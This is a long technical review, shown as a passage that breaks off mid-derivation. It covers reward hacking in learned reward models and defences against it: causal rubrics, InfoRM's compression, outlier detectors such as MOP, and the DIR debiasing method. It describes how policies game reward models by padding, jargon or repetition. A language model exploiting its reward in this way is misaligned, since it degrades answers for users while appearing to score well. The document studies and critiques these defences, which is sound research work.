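# Causal rubrics and information-theoretic regularisation as defences against reward hacking in learned reward models

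## How a reward model learns the wrong cues

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, its estimate of how good the answer is. Developers of large language models train it on comparisons in which people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The trained model then replaces those people, who could not score the millions of answers it can. Developers use its scores to pick the best of several answers or to train a language model further, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

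The main problem with this arrangement is reward hacking, in which the language model's score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls. Much of this hacking exploits cues that accompany good answers in the comparisons without making them good. Answer length is the standard example. Two families of defence address such cues. One uses a rubric, a list of qualities for judging an answer, to build training examples in which those qualities decide the outcome. The other uses information theory to limit what information from an answer can affect the reward model's score.

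### From comparisons to a score

Most later work follows the template of InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. GPT-3 first learned to imitate demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 other prompts, and every ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. The researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on those pairs and used its scores to train the policy, the usual name for the language model being optimised. The contractors who ranked the answers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons.

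To get from comparisons to scores one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the other one, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$. Then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

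The difference between two scores is therefore the log odds that a person prefers the first answer to the second. A difference of 0 means an even chance, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

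where $D$ is the dataset of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the data determine only the differences between scores, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. They also work through the case where the score is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, with $\phi$ the features that the network extracts and $\eta$ their weights. Training the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference in features between the two answers. Logistic regression gives weight to any feature that helps predict the label, regardless of why it helps.

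### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model's weights unchanged but changes the distribution of answers that users see. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The standard formula for best-of-$N$ is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives about 1.8 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for $N = 16$ and only about 10 for $N = 60{,}000$.

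Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy where training starts, and $\beta > 0$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. The objective has an exact solution, $\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, which weights each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A small $\beta$ means strong optimisation, and halving $\beta$ squares the factor.

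Measuring how strong optimisation affects real quality takes a great many human labels, so for a while the evidence was anecdotal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this problem by replacing the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score, the gold reward, served as the better measure of quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs, which the researchers used to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they optimised against a proxy's score, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward peaked and then fell. For best-of-$N$, the gold reward followed the curve $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each proxy, so the peak comes at $d = a/2b$. The researchers chose this curve using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and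 it then predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$. More comparisons and larger proxies helped. In their runs, the KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training earlier and did not increase the gold reward at a given divergence, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

Dropping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies directly on comparisons and found that win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell much as gold reward does with a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent this.

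More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the Gao experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward they could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Squaring the size of the dataset raises this term by 41%. For their smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits barely better than $\log M$ ($R^2$ of 0.992 against 0.990), so the exact form is less certain than the general conclusion that returns diminish sharply. In both experiments the gold reward is itself a model's score, so the results leave out any gap between the labels and what people want.

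### Causal and spurious attributes

Gao and colleagues suspect that gold reward falls mainly because the policy leaves the range of answers on which the proxy learned. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns that longer is always better, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where this holds. They also describe a case where length and quality share a cause, such as informativeness, and selecting for length yields longer answers that are no more informative. If the proxy were just the gold reward plus well-behaved independent noise, optimisation would waste some effort on the noise, but gold reward would still rise.

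Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, state the distinction formally. A causal attribute is a property that makes an answer to the prompt better or worse, such as factual accuracy or relevance. A spurious attribute goes with preferred answers in the data but has no such effect. If $C(y)$ collects the causal attributes of an answer and $S(y)$ the spurious ones, their assumption is that the true reward has the form

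$$r^*(x,y) = f\big(x, C(y)\big),$$

so that once the prompt and $C(y)$ are known, $S(y)$ has nothing to add. They assume as well that the link from causal attributes to reward would survive a change of labellers or of the model that wrote the answers, while correlations with spurious attributes might not. A causal rubric is then a list of the attributes in $C$.

Under this definition, length may still correlate with quality, but it should not change the score once the causal attributes are equal. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where padding can lengthen a correct solution from 171 words to 477 without making it wrong. An older model was at chance in telling correct solutions from incorrect ones of ordinary length, yet it chose the correct ones at a high rate once they were padded. Several newer models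 erred the other way and scored short wrong solutions above long correct ones, apparently because their makers had curated the training data against verbosity. In the clinical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning answers were systematically longer, but the extra length did not correlate with better scores on the criteria that matter for safety.

### A worked example with two cues

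It is tempting to blame such behaviour on poor training. A small constructed example shows that good training is enough.

Suppose a reward model can detect which of two answers is longer and which scores better on its estimate of quality. The longer answer is preferred in 80% of pairs, and the one with the better quality estimate is preferred in 75%. The two cues are independent given the label, so an error in one doesn't change the probability of an error in the other. Suppose also that length is spurious.

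If the two answers start with even odds, the log odds from each cue add up by Bayes' rule. Length contributes $\ln(0.80/0.20) = \ln 4 = 1.39$ and quality contributes $\ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3 = 1.10$. When the cues conflict, the log odds favour the longer answer that reads as worse by $\ln 4 - \ln 3 = 0.29$, which corresponds to a probability of $4/7$, or 57%.

| The preferred answer is | Share of pairs | Probability that the best predictor gives it |
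|---|---|---|
| longer and reads as better | 60% | 92% |
| longer but reads as worse | 20% | 57% |
| shorter but reads as better | 15% | 43% |
| shorter and reads as worse | 5% | 8% |

No other use of the two cues achieves a lower Bradley–Terry loss on these data. The predictor ranks 80% of pairs correctly. A model that ignored length and went by quality alone would manage 75%, and its loss would be 0.56 nats per pair instead of 0.42. A developer who compared the two on fresh pairs from the same source would keep the one that uses length. (The same arithmetic is one reason why corrections for length can backfire, as in the cases of reduced accuracy that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects.)

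This score gives 1.39 points for a long answer and 1.10 for one that reads well. When a policy is optimised against it with $\beta = 1$, the solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of a long, poor answer against a short, good one by $4/3$. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by $(4/3)^{10}$, or about 18. An answer that is both long and good still scores highest, so the harm arises where length is easier to produce than quality, which is probably the case on hard prompts. The problem is worse with real answers because length is a matter of degree. If the score rises with word count, the policy can keep adding words until they outweigh any shortfall in quality.

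Mutual information expresses the same facts in the units that the second family of defences works with. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables $U$ and $V$ with joint distribution $p(u,v)$ and separate distributions $p(u)$ and $p(v)$,

$$I(U;V) = \mathbb{E}_{p(u,v)}\left[\log \frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}\right].$$

Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) builds on it because, unlike an ordinary correlation coefficient, it also registers non-linear dependence. In the example, length, the spurious cue, carries more information about the label than the reading of quality does: 0.19 nats (0.28 bits) against 0.13 nats (0.19 bits).

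The 80% figure looks high for a single cue. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection of comparisons used to train many open reward models. When only one answer used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. Length differs little in the dataset of *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), where chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. A cue at 65.5% earns a weight of only 0.64, so the reading of quality would outweigh it. But two independent cues of that strength add up to 1.28, which again outweighs the reading of quality.

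In some datasets, length is an even better guide than in the example. In 99.3% of the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was the one designed to be of higher quality. Human judges picked the higher-quality output only 66.9% of the time, so a rule that always picked the longer output would have beaten them. A reward model that ignored length would lose a strong predictor on such data, whether or not length causes quality.

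Actual reward models seem to rely on such cues more heavily than the example predicts. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to magnify one cue at a time, then compared reward models' choices with the majority vote of human judges. Across five cues, the presence of the cue correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with the human judges' choices. On jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, although a skew of 54.4% in the training data justifies a weight of just 0.18. The rewrites may explain part of the discrepancy, since they presumably contain more jargon than ordinary answers do. But a policy being optimised can also produce exaggerated answers, so this does not make the result much less worrying.

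Four proposals try to keep such cues out of the score. In Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, a language model rewrites answers along causal rubrics, and the reward model trains on the resulting pairs. InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues published in 2024, compresses the reward model's internal representation of an answer in the hope of discarding information irrelevant to preference. Li and colleagues ask the developer to name biases, such as length, and train the reward model to carry as little information about them as possible. The fourth splits the representation into a causal and a non-causal part and computes the score from the causal part.

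## Compressing the reward model's representation

In an ordinary reward model, the final layer can use anything that the network extracts from an answer. InfoRM restricts this without changing the comparisons used for training. The network must compress each answer into a short, noisy vector before scoring it, and training penalises the amount of information that the vector carries. If the penalty is strong enough, the network should keep the information that determines preferences and drop the rest.

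Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) based *InfoRM* on the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000 and Alemi and colleagues adapted to neural networks in 2016. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) added a penalty for use during reinforcement learning, a statistic for detecting hacking, and tests on more language models. They argue that reward hacking arises because many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, even when comparisons are plentiful, so a reward model can learn one that relies on length.

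### From mutual information to a loss

Write $X$ for the text that the reward model reads, $Y$ for the label that records which answer won, and $S$ for the vector in between, the latent representation. (This $S$ has nothing to do with the spurious attributes $S(y)$, and $\beta$ is now a price on information, not a penalty on the policy.) The objective is

$$\max\; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S\mid Y).$$

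The first term is the information the vector carries about the label. The second is the information it carries about the text beyond what the label accounts for.

Nobody can calculate these terms directly, since that would take the full distribution of texts. The usual way round this is to maximise something that is never larger than the objective. The derivation starts with the conditional term. The network computes $S$ from $X$ alone, so $S$ holds nothing about $Y$ that $X$ lacks, and the chain rule for mutual information gives

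$$I(X;S\mid Y) = I(X;S) - I(S;Y) \le I(X;S).$$

A penalty on $I(X;S)$ is therefore too large by $\beta\, I(S;Y)$. A binary label carries at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the excess is at most 0.07 nats.

For the information about the label, write $I(S;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid S)$, where $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty. The true probability of the label given the vector is unknown, so a second network, the decoder, supplies an estimate $q(y\mid s)$. No estimate can have a higher average log-likelihood than the true probability, and $H(Y)$ is never negative, which gives

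$$I(S;Y) \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y\mid s)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y\mid s)\big].$$

That leaves $I(X;S)$. It equals the average KL divergence between $p(s\mid x)$, the distribution of vectors for one text, and $p(s)$, the distribution over all texts. The latter is intractable, so the method substitutes a fixed distribution $m(s)$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The substitution adds $\mathrm{KL}(p(s)\,\|\,m(s))$, which cannot be negative, so the result is an upper bound on the cost. Putting the pieces together,

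$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S\mid Y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y\mid s)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x)\,\|\,m(s)\big)\big].$$

Training maximises the right-hand side.

The encoder that produces $p(s\mid x)$ is a language model with an extra output layer. For each answer it outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ in every dimension, and the vector is a random draw from the Gaussian they define. Gradient descent needs to know how the loss responds to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and a bare random draw hides this. The standard trick is to draw noise $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian first and then compute

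$$s = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\epsilon,$$

which is an ordinary differentiable function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. A small decoder network $g$ turns $s$ into a score for the Bradley–Terry model. With one draw per answer, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(g(s_w)-g(s_l)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x_w)\,\|\,m(s)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x_l)\,\|\,m(s)\big)\Big],$$

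where $x_w$ and $x_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers, each joined to its prompt, and the $\sigma$ outside the logarithm's brackets is the logistic function as before. Without the two KL terms this would be the usual reward-model loss with some noise in the middle. In the 2024 tests, Miao and colleagues got the best results with 128 dimensions and $\beta = 0.1$.

The price of a single dimension has a closed form, $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2)$. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 costs nothing, and it carries nothing either, because every answer then produces the same noise. With mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 the cost is

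$$\tfrac12\,(1 + 0.25 - 1 + 1.386) = 0.82 \text{ nats},$$

which adds 0.082 to the loss at $\beta = 0.1$. This buys a rather blurred distinction. If another answer has mean 0 and the same standard deviation, random draws for the two answers come out in the wrong order about 8% of the time. Cutting the standard deviation to 0.1 all but removes such mix-ups, and raises the cost to 2.3 nats.

A network that encodes nothing has a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.69$ per pair and no KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, a trained network should therefore encode at most $0.69/0.1 = 6.9$ nats per pair on average, or about 3.5 per answer, because otherwise encoding nothing would give a lower total loss. That is enough for about four of the 128 dimensions to carry 0.82 nats each, or for a larger number to carry less.

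Miao and colleagues also quote a theorem that gives an upper bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss. The bound decreases as $I(X;S)$ decreases, but it applies only to new answers from the same distribution as the training data. A policy that exploits a reward model produces answers outside that distribution, so the theorem offers little assurance against reward hacking.

### Hacked answers as outliers

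The two papers also claim that compression exposes hacking. To test this, the researchers compared answers from the reference policy with answers from the same model after reinforcement learning. They gave GPT-4 a list of symptoms (severe repetition, refusal of harmless requests, long stretches off the topic) and asked it which answers showed any of them. They then plotted all the answers in InfoRM's latent space. The answers GPT-4 marked as hacked lay well away from the reference policy's answers, while most of the trained model's other answers lay among the reference policy's. The 2024 paper has such plots for sixteen datasets, and the 2025 paper for fifteen datasets and four language models. The pattern was unreliable in an ordinary reward model's latent space, where some of the outliers were normal answers.

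The first measure built on this was the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). An algorithm groups the trained policy's answers into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_n$, and $d_i$ is the straight-line distance from the centre of cluster $C_i$ to the nearest reference answer. The index is

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_i|\, d_i,$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of answers in the cluster. When Miao and colleagues trained a policy against an ordinary reward model on helpfulness prompts, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. They suggest stopping when the index changes by more than ten times its average change so far. They also concede that it reacts with some delay and needs answers to a set of test prompts each time.

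In 2025 they replaced straight-line distance with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a point is given the spread of the data in each direction. If $\bar{s}$ is the mean vector of the reference policy's answers and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, then

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\bar{s})^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\bar{s})}.$$

If two uncorrelated dimensions have mean 0 and variances 4 and 0.25, the point $(2,2)$ has squared Mahalanobis distance $2^2/4 + 2^2/0.25 = 17$, and the point $(4,0)$ has squared distance $4^2/4 = 4$. In a straight line, $(4,0)$ is farther from the mean. Its Mahalanobis distance is smaller because reference answers stray by 4 in the wide dimension far more often than they stray by 2 in the narrow one.

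If the reference vectors are Gaussian, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. In two dimensions, the chance of a squared distance above $d^2$ is $e^{-d^2/2}$, which is 0.0002 for the point $(2,2)$ and 0.135 for $(4,0)$. At a threshold of $p = 0.01$, which corresponds to a squared distance of 9.2, the test flags $(2,2)$ but not $(4,0)$. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of a policy's answers that the test flags.

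The penalty, called IBL (for information bottleneck latent), puts the same distance into the objective for reinforcement learning:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x) - \gamma\, D(s)\,\big],$$

where $\gamma$ sets its strength. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the point $(2,2)$ loses 0.41 of its score and $(4,0)$ loses 0.20. In 128 dimensions a typical reference answer already has a squared distance of about 128, and the 1% threshold is near 168. An answer on the threshold therefore pays only 0.17 more than a typical one, and the penalty matters mainly for answers far beyond it.

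Miao and colleagues prefer IBL to the usual KL penalty because IBL lets the wording change freely as long as the vectors stay in the usual region, while the KL penalty holds the policy close to the reference policy's probabilities for each word.

They also offer a theoretical justification. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of the entries in the vector, and that the true weights lie within some ellipsoid around the estimated ones. A cautious policy would optimise the lowest score that any weights in the ellipsoid could give. That score equals the estimated score minus a multiple of a Mahalanobis distance, which has the same form as IBL once they move its centre to the reference mean. The argument requires the compared answers to come from the reference policy, but in the experiments they came from Anthropic's published comparisons, while the reference policy was trained on ShareGPT,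 a collection of chatbot conversations. The argument also assumes a linear score, and the decoder is not linear. A more important limitation seems to be that this kind of caution guards against poorly estimated weights, whereas the problem with length is that its weight isn't zero. That weight is probably among the best estimated, because length varies a great deal among ordinary answers.

MOP needs to be interpreted with some care. Before testing, the researchers discard reference answers outside a high-probability ellipsoid so that the rest look more Gaussian, then apply a further mapping that makes hacked answers easier to distinguish. After these steps, a $p$-value of 0.01 no longer means one false alarm in a hundred, though both steps may be sensible in a detector. It is also unsurprising that InfoRM with IBL has the lowest MOP, because IBL trains the policy to reduce the distance that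 MOP is based on.

### What the experiments found

The simulated experiments follow the design of Gao and colleagues and use a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The proxy reward models had 70 million, 410 million or 1.4 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. In one version, Miao and colleagues mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate annotators who often disagree.

With the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold reward fell late in training while the proxy reward kept rising, and the mislabelled data made this worse. With InfoRM, both rewards rose throughout the runs, with or without the mislabelling. Adding InfoRM raised the final gold reward more than enlarging the proxy did. InfoRM also continued to perform well when the policy trained on prompts from a different collection, where the ordinary reward model did much worse. A KL penalty on the ordinary model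 helped up to a coefficient of 0.001, but larger coefficients lowered the final gold reward, and no setting matched InfoRM.

These results are good, but they are more relevant to noise than to bias. Wrong labels that are unrelated to the answers' content take a lot of information to memorise, so a bottleneck should discourage memorising them. Such labels also weaken every cue alike. In the two-cue example, flipping a quarter of the labels would reduce the accuracy of length from 80% to 65% and of the quality reading from 75% to 62.5%, so length would still be the more accurate cue. Also, if the gold model is itself biased towards long answers, the simulation counts that bias as quality.

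In the 2025 experiments, Miao and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, then used them to train four language models. They had no gold model and instead asked GPT-4 which of two policies gave the better answer. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first position. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses for the method named first, and the rest are ties.

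| Comparison | Prompts | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against ordinary reward model | helpful | 58.5–13.9 | 40.5–20.1 | 75.5–8.6 | 71.1–13.4 |
| InfoRM against ordinary model with KL penalty | harmless | 34.9–28.4 | 25.1–27.3 | 37.6–32.9 | 29.7–37.8 |
| InfoRM with IBL against ordinary model with KL penalty | harmless | 42.8–16.1 | 42.1–18.8 | 45.2–20.2 | 33.9–27.1 |
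| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM alone | helpful | 28.2–24.2 | 25.8–20.8 | 31.5–19.4 | 31.5–28.1 |
| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM with KL penalty | harmless | 30.0–24.2 | 32.0–26.0 | 33.3–27.2 | 31.6–27.5 |
| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM with KL penalty | helpful | 57.0–13.0 | 62.4–16.8 | 50.7–15.9 | 51.2–17.0 |

InfoRM easily beats an ordinary reward model with no KL penalty. On harmlessness, though, giving the baseline a KL penalty closes most of the gap, and it reverses the result for two of the four language models. With Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM beats the unpenalised baseline by 69.7% to 5.9% but loses to the penalised one by 37.8% to 29.7%. InfoRM also loses to the penalised baseline on a separate set of safety prompts with the same two models. InfoRM on its own also declined on harmlessness late in training, which the researchers attribute to some remaining hacking.

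IBL repairs much of this. Its margin over InfoRM alone is between 15 and 26 points on harmlessness, but only 3 to 5 points on helpfulness for three of the four models. With 500 test prompts, the standard error of such a margin would be about 3 points. On the AlpacaFarm prompts with Llama2-7B, the margin is 1 point. Compared with a KL penalty on the same reward model, IBL is 4 to 6 points better on harmlessness and 34 to 46 points better on helpfulness. If the judge's verdicts are accurate, IBL is useful because it prevents harmlessness from deteriorating about as well as a KL penalty does, while giving up much less helpfulness.

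The same version of GPT-4 both labels the hacked answers and picks the winners. The two measurements agree, but they would also agree if they shared a mistake. All the symptoms on GPT-4's list are gross failures that a reader would notice at once. A fluent answer padded with jargon has none of them, and a judge biased towards such answers would pick it as the winner. Miao and colleagues defend GPT-4 by citing its close agreement with human judges, though they too found that its win rates depend on the wording of the instructions.

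Tests of accuracy on fixed comparisons avoid this difficulty. On held-out comparisons from the training source, InfoRM and the ordinary reward model were mostly within half a point of each other. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, InfoRM gained between 1.2 and 3.8 points across the four language models. It gained less on RM-Bench, between 0.4 and 1.2 points. RM-Bench sets differences in style against subtle differences in content, so a method that removed spurious cues should have gained most there.

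### Whether a predictive shortcut survives

Miao and colleagues say the bottleneck removes information irrelevant to human preference, but the objective represents that preference only by the label $Y$. A cue that predicts the label therefore counts as relevant, whether or not it makes an answer better.

In the two-cue example, length carries 0.28 bits of information about the label, and the quality reading carries 0.19. Suppose the representation can record which answer is longer, which reads as better, both, or neither. Recording each cue takes one bit, and the objective penalises the part of that bit that is not about the label.

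| The representation records | Bits about the label | Bits charged for | Objective at $\beta = 0.1$ | Objective at $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.40 | 1.53 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| length only | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| quality only | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, it is best to keep both cues, and the bottleneck changes nothing. When $\beta$ is between 0.15 and 0.39, it is best to keep only length, and above 0.39, to keep neither. Keeping only quality is not the best choice at any $\beta$. InfoRM's thresholds would differ, because it encodes the two answers separately and can record a cue with some noise, but neither difference seems to favour quality over length.

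Longer answers may win only because people want detail, and length comes with it. Miao and colleagues say that detail is relevant to preference and sheer length is not. If the representation already records detail, and detail fully explains why longer answers win, then length adds no information about the label and the bottleneck drops it to save bits. But this requires a network that can read the causal attributes accurately. In the example, the reading of quality is imperfect, so length still adds 0.21 bits of information about the label. And if the labellers themselves favour long answers, length adds information even when the reading of quality is perfect.

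On a dozen datasets, policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained against an ordinary reward model, and in the 2025 experiments IBL shortened them further. This is the best evidence that compression makes the reward model rely less on length, because counting words doesn't require a judge. But the answers may also be shorter because they repeat themselves less. Severe repetition is one symptom of hacking in these experiments, and a method that prevented it would shorten the average answer even if its reward model still gave the higher score to the longer of two sound answers. Separating the two explanations would require varying length while holding content fixed and measuring how InfoRM's score changes.

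At $\beta = 0.1$, the same all-or-nothing rule drops any lone cue that picks the winner in fewer than about 68% of pairs. The skews towards jargon and lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues found both fall below that threshold, so a bottleneck could plausibly cure reward models' excessive reliance on jargon. But because the rule selects cues only by predictive strength, it would also drop a causal attribute that predicts the label weakly, such as a kind of factual error that labellers often miss. Li and colleagues avoid this by explicitly penalising information about biases that the developer names.

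Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, go further and argue that compression actively favours shortcuts. They study models that learn to solve problems from a reward $R$ for correct final answers. The input contains a causal feature $C$, the reasoning that the problem requires, and a shortcut $F$, such as a familiar pattern of words. They assume that $F$ screens off $C$ in the training data,

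$$R \perp C \mid F,$$

so that once $F$ is known, $C$ says nothing more about the reward. They also assume that $F$ is much easier to learn, in the sense that it takes far fewer examples. Then a representation of $F$ alone predicts the training reward as well as any other. Since it is also the easiest to reach, training tends to settle on it, and it contains no information about $C$ beyond what $F$ already gives.

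The conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the assumptions. The screening assumption fails in the two-cue example, because the quality reading adds 0.12 bits about the label even when length is known. Compression also plays a smaller part than the framing suggests. The proof compares how hard the features are to learn and never uses the bottleneck's penalty on information, which Chen and colleagues call a "conceptual surrogate" for what training does. If the argument holds, it therefore applies to an ordinary reward model as much as to InfoRM. Features that are easy to learn also don't always take few bits to store. For example, an exact word count is trivial to compute but takes more bits than a yes-or-no verdict on whether a proof is valid.

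To test a related point, they took 472 school mathematics problems and changed the rules, for instance by putting addition before multiplication. They compared models that had learned from feedback on final answers with models that had learned from feedback on each step. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy under the new rules fell from 79.2% to 43.6% with feedback on final answers, but only from 81.1% to 73.4% with feedback on steps. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states, using problems in which, for example, a plus sign stood for multiplication. In the model trained on final answers, the classifiers could identify the printed symbol from the first layer, but were near chance on the operation it stood for. In the model trained on steps, they could identify the operation in the later layers. This is decent evidence that a shortcut can crowd out the causal feature, although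 each probing result comes from a single run. The experiment did not vary the strength of the bottleneck, so it provides no evidence about the bottleneck's effect.

A second theorem in the same paper is perhaps more useful here. It gives a lower bound on the error on new kinds of problem, which depends on how much of the problem space the shortcut gets right, not on the number of training examples. For reward models, this would mean that adding more comparisons in which the longer answer is also the better one does not help. Comparisons in which the longer answer is not better would help, but a bottleneck cannot supply them.

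### Good answers that look unusual

IBL and MOP both treat distance from the reference policy's answers as a sign of reward hacking. But reinforcement learning is meant to produce better answers than the reference policy does. Since the compressed representation is supposed to capture quality, an answer much better than the policy's usual ones may well be an outlier in it.

Miao and colleagues found that the trained model's answers mostly stayed close to the reference answers when GPT-4 considered them normal. This is reassuring about modest improvements, at least for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters after a single pass through the prompts. The evidence is plots of the distributions, so it is hard to say how often a good answer ends up in the tail.

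A simplified case shows how the penalty treats such answers. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and that scores among the reference answers have a standard deviation of 1. Moving one unit of Mahalanobis distance in the direction that raises the score fastest then adds 1 to the score and, at $\gamma = 0.1$, 0.1 to the penalty. The score therefore rises faster than the penalty however far the policy moves in that direction. As a result, the penalty doesn't prevent novel answers that the reward model correctly scores as better, but it also doesn't prevent hacked answers that exploit the same direction. Heavy-tailed errors in the reward would make this hacking problem worse. The penalty most strongly discourages answers that are unusual in ways that add little to the score.

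Some of those will be good answers. Suppose the reference policy rarely admits that it doesn't know something, so that the narrow dimension in the earlier example (variance 0.25) reflects such admissions. An honest "I don't know" might then sit at $(2,2)$ and lose 0.41 of its score, while a confident guess at the centre loses nothing. Training favours the guess unless the reward model scores honesty highly enough to make up the difference. A policy that learned to admit ignorance at the right moments would also raise MOP, as would one that learned to repeat itself, so a developer who used MOP to decide when to stop could end the run in response to an improvement.

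## Removing information about named biases

A bottleneck does not separate length from quality, and Li and colleagues argue that compression cannot guarantee the removal of any particular bias. Their method, DIR (Debiasing via Information optimization for Reward models), came out in December 2025 from Alibaba's Qwen application team and academic partners. With DIR, the developer names a bias and records it for every comparison, and training penalises the reward model for carrying information about it.

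### The objective and its two bounds

For a pair of answers $y$ and $\bar y$, let $b$ be the named attribute, such as which answer is longer, and let $\hat Y$ be the preference. The objective is

$$\max\; I(\hat Y;\, x, y, \bar y) - \lambda\, I(\hat Y;\, b),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of information about the bias. The first term needs nothing new. The lower bound that gave InfoRM its decoder applies again, with the reward model's own Bradley–Terry probability as the decoder. Apart from a constant, the bound is the average log-probability of the recorded choices, so maximising it is the same as minimising the usual ranking loss.

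The second term has to go down, so it needs an upper bound. The prediction depends on the texts only through $H$, the network's final internal representation of the pair, and processing cannot add information, so $I(\hat Y;b) \le I(H;b)$. For the right-hand side DIR uses a bound from Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, short for contrastive log-ratio upper bound:

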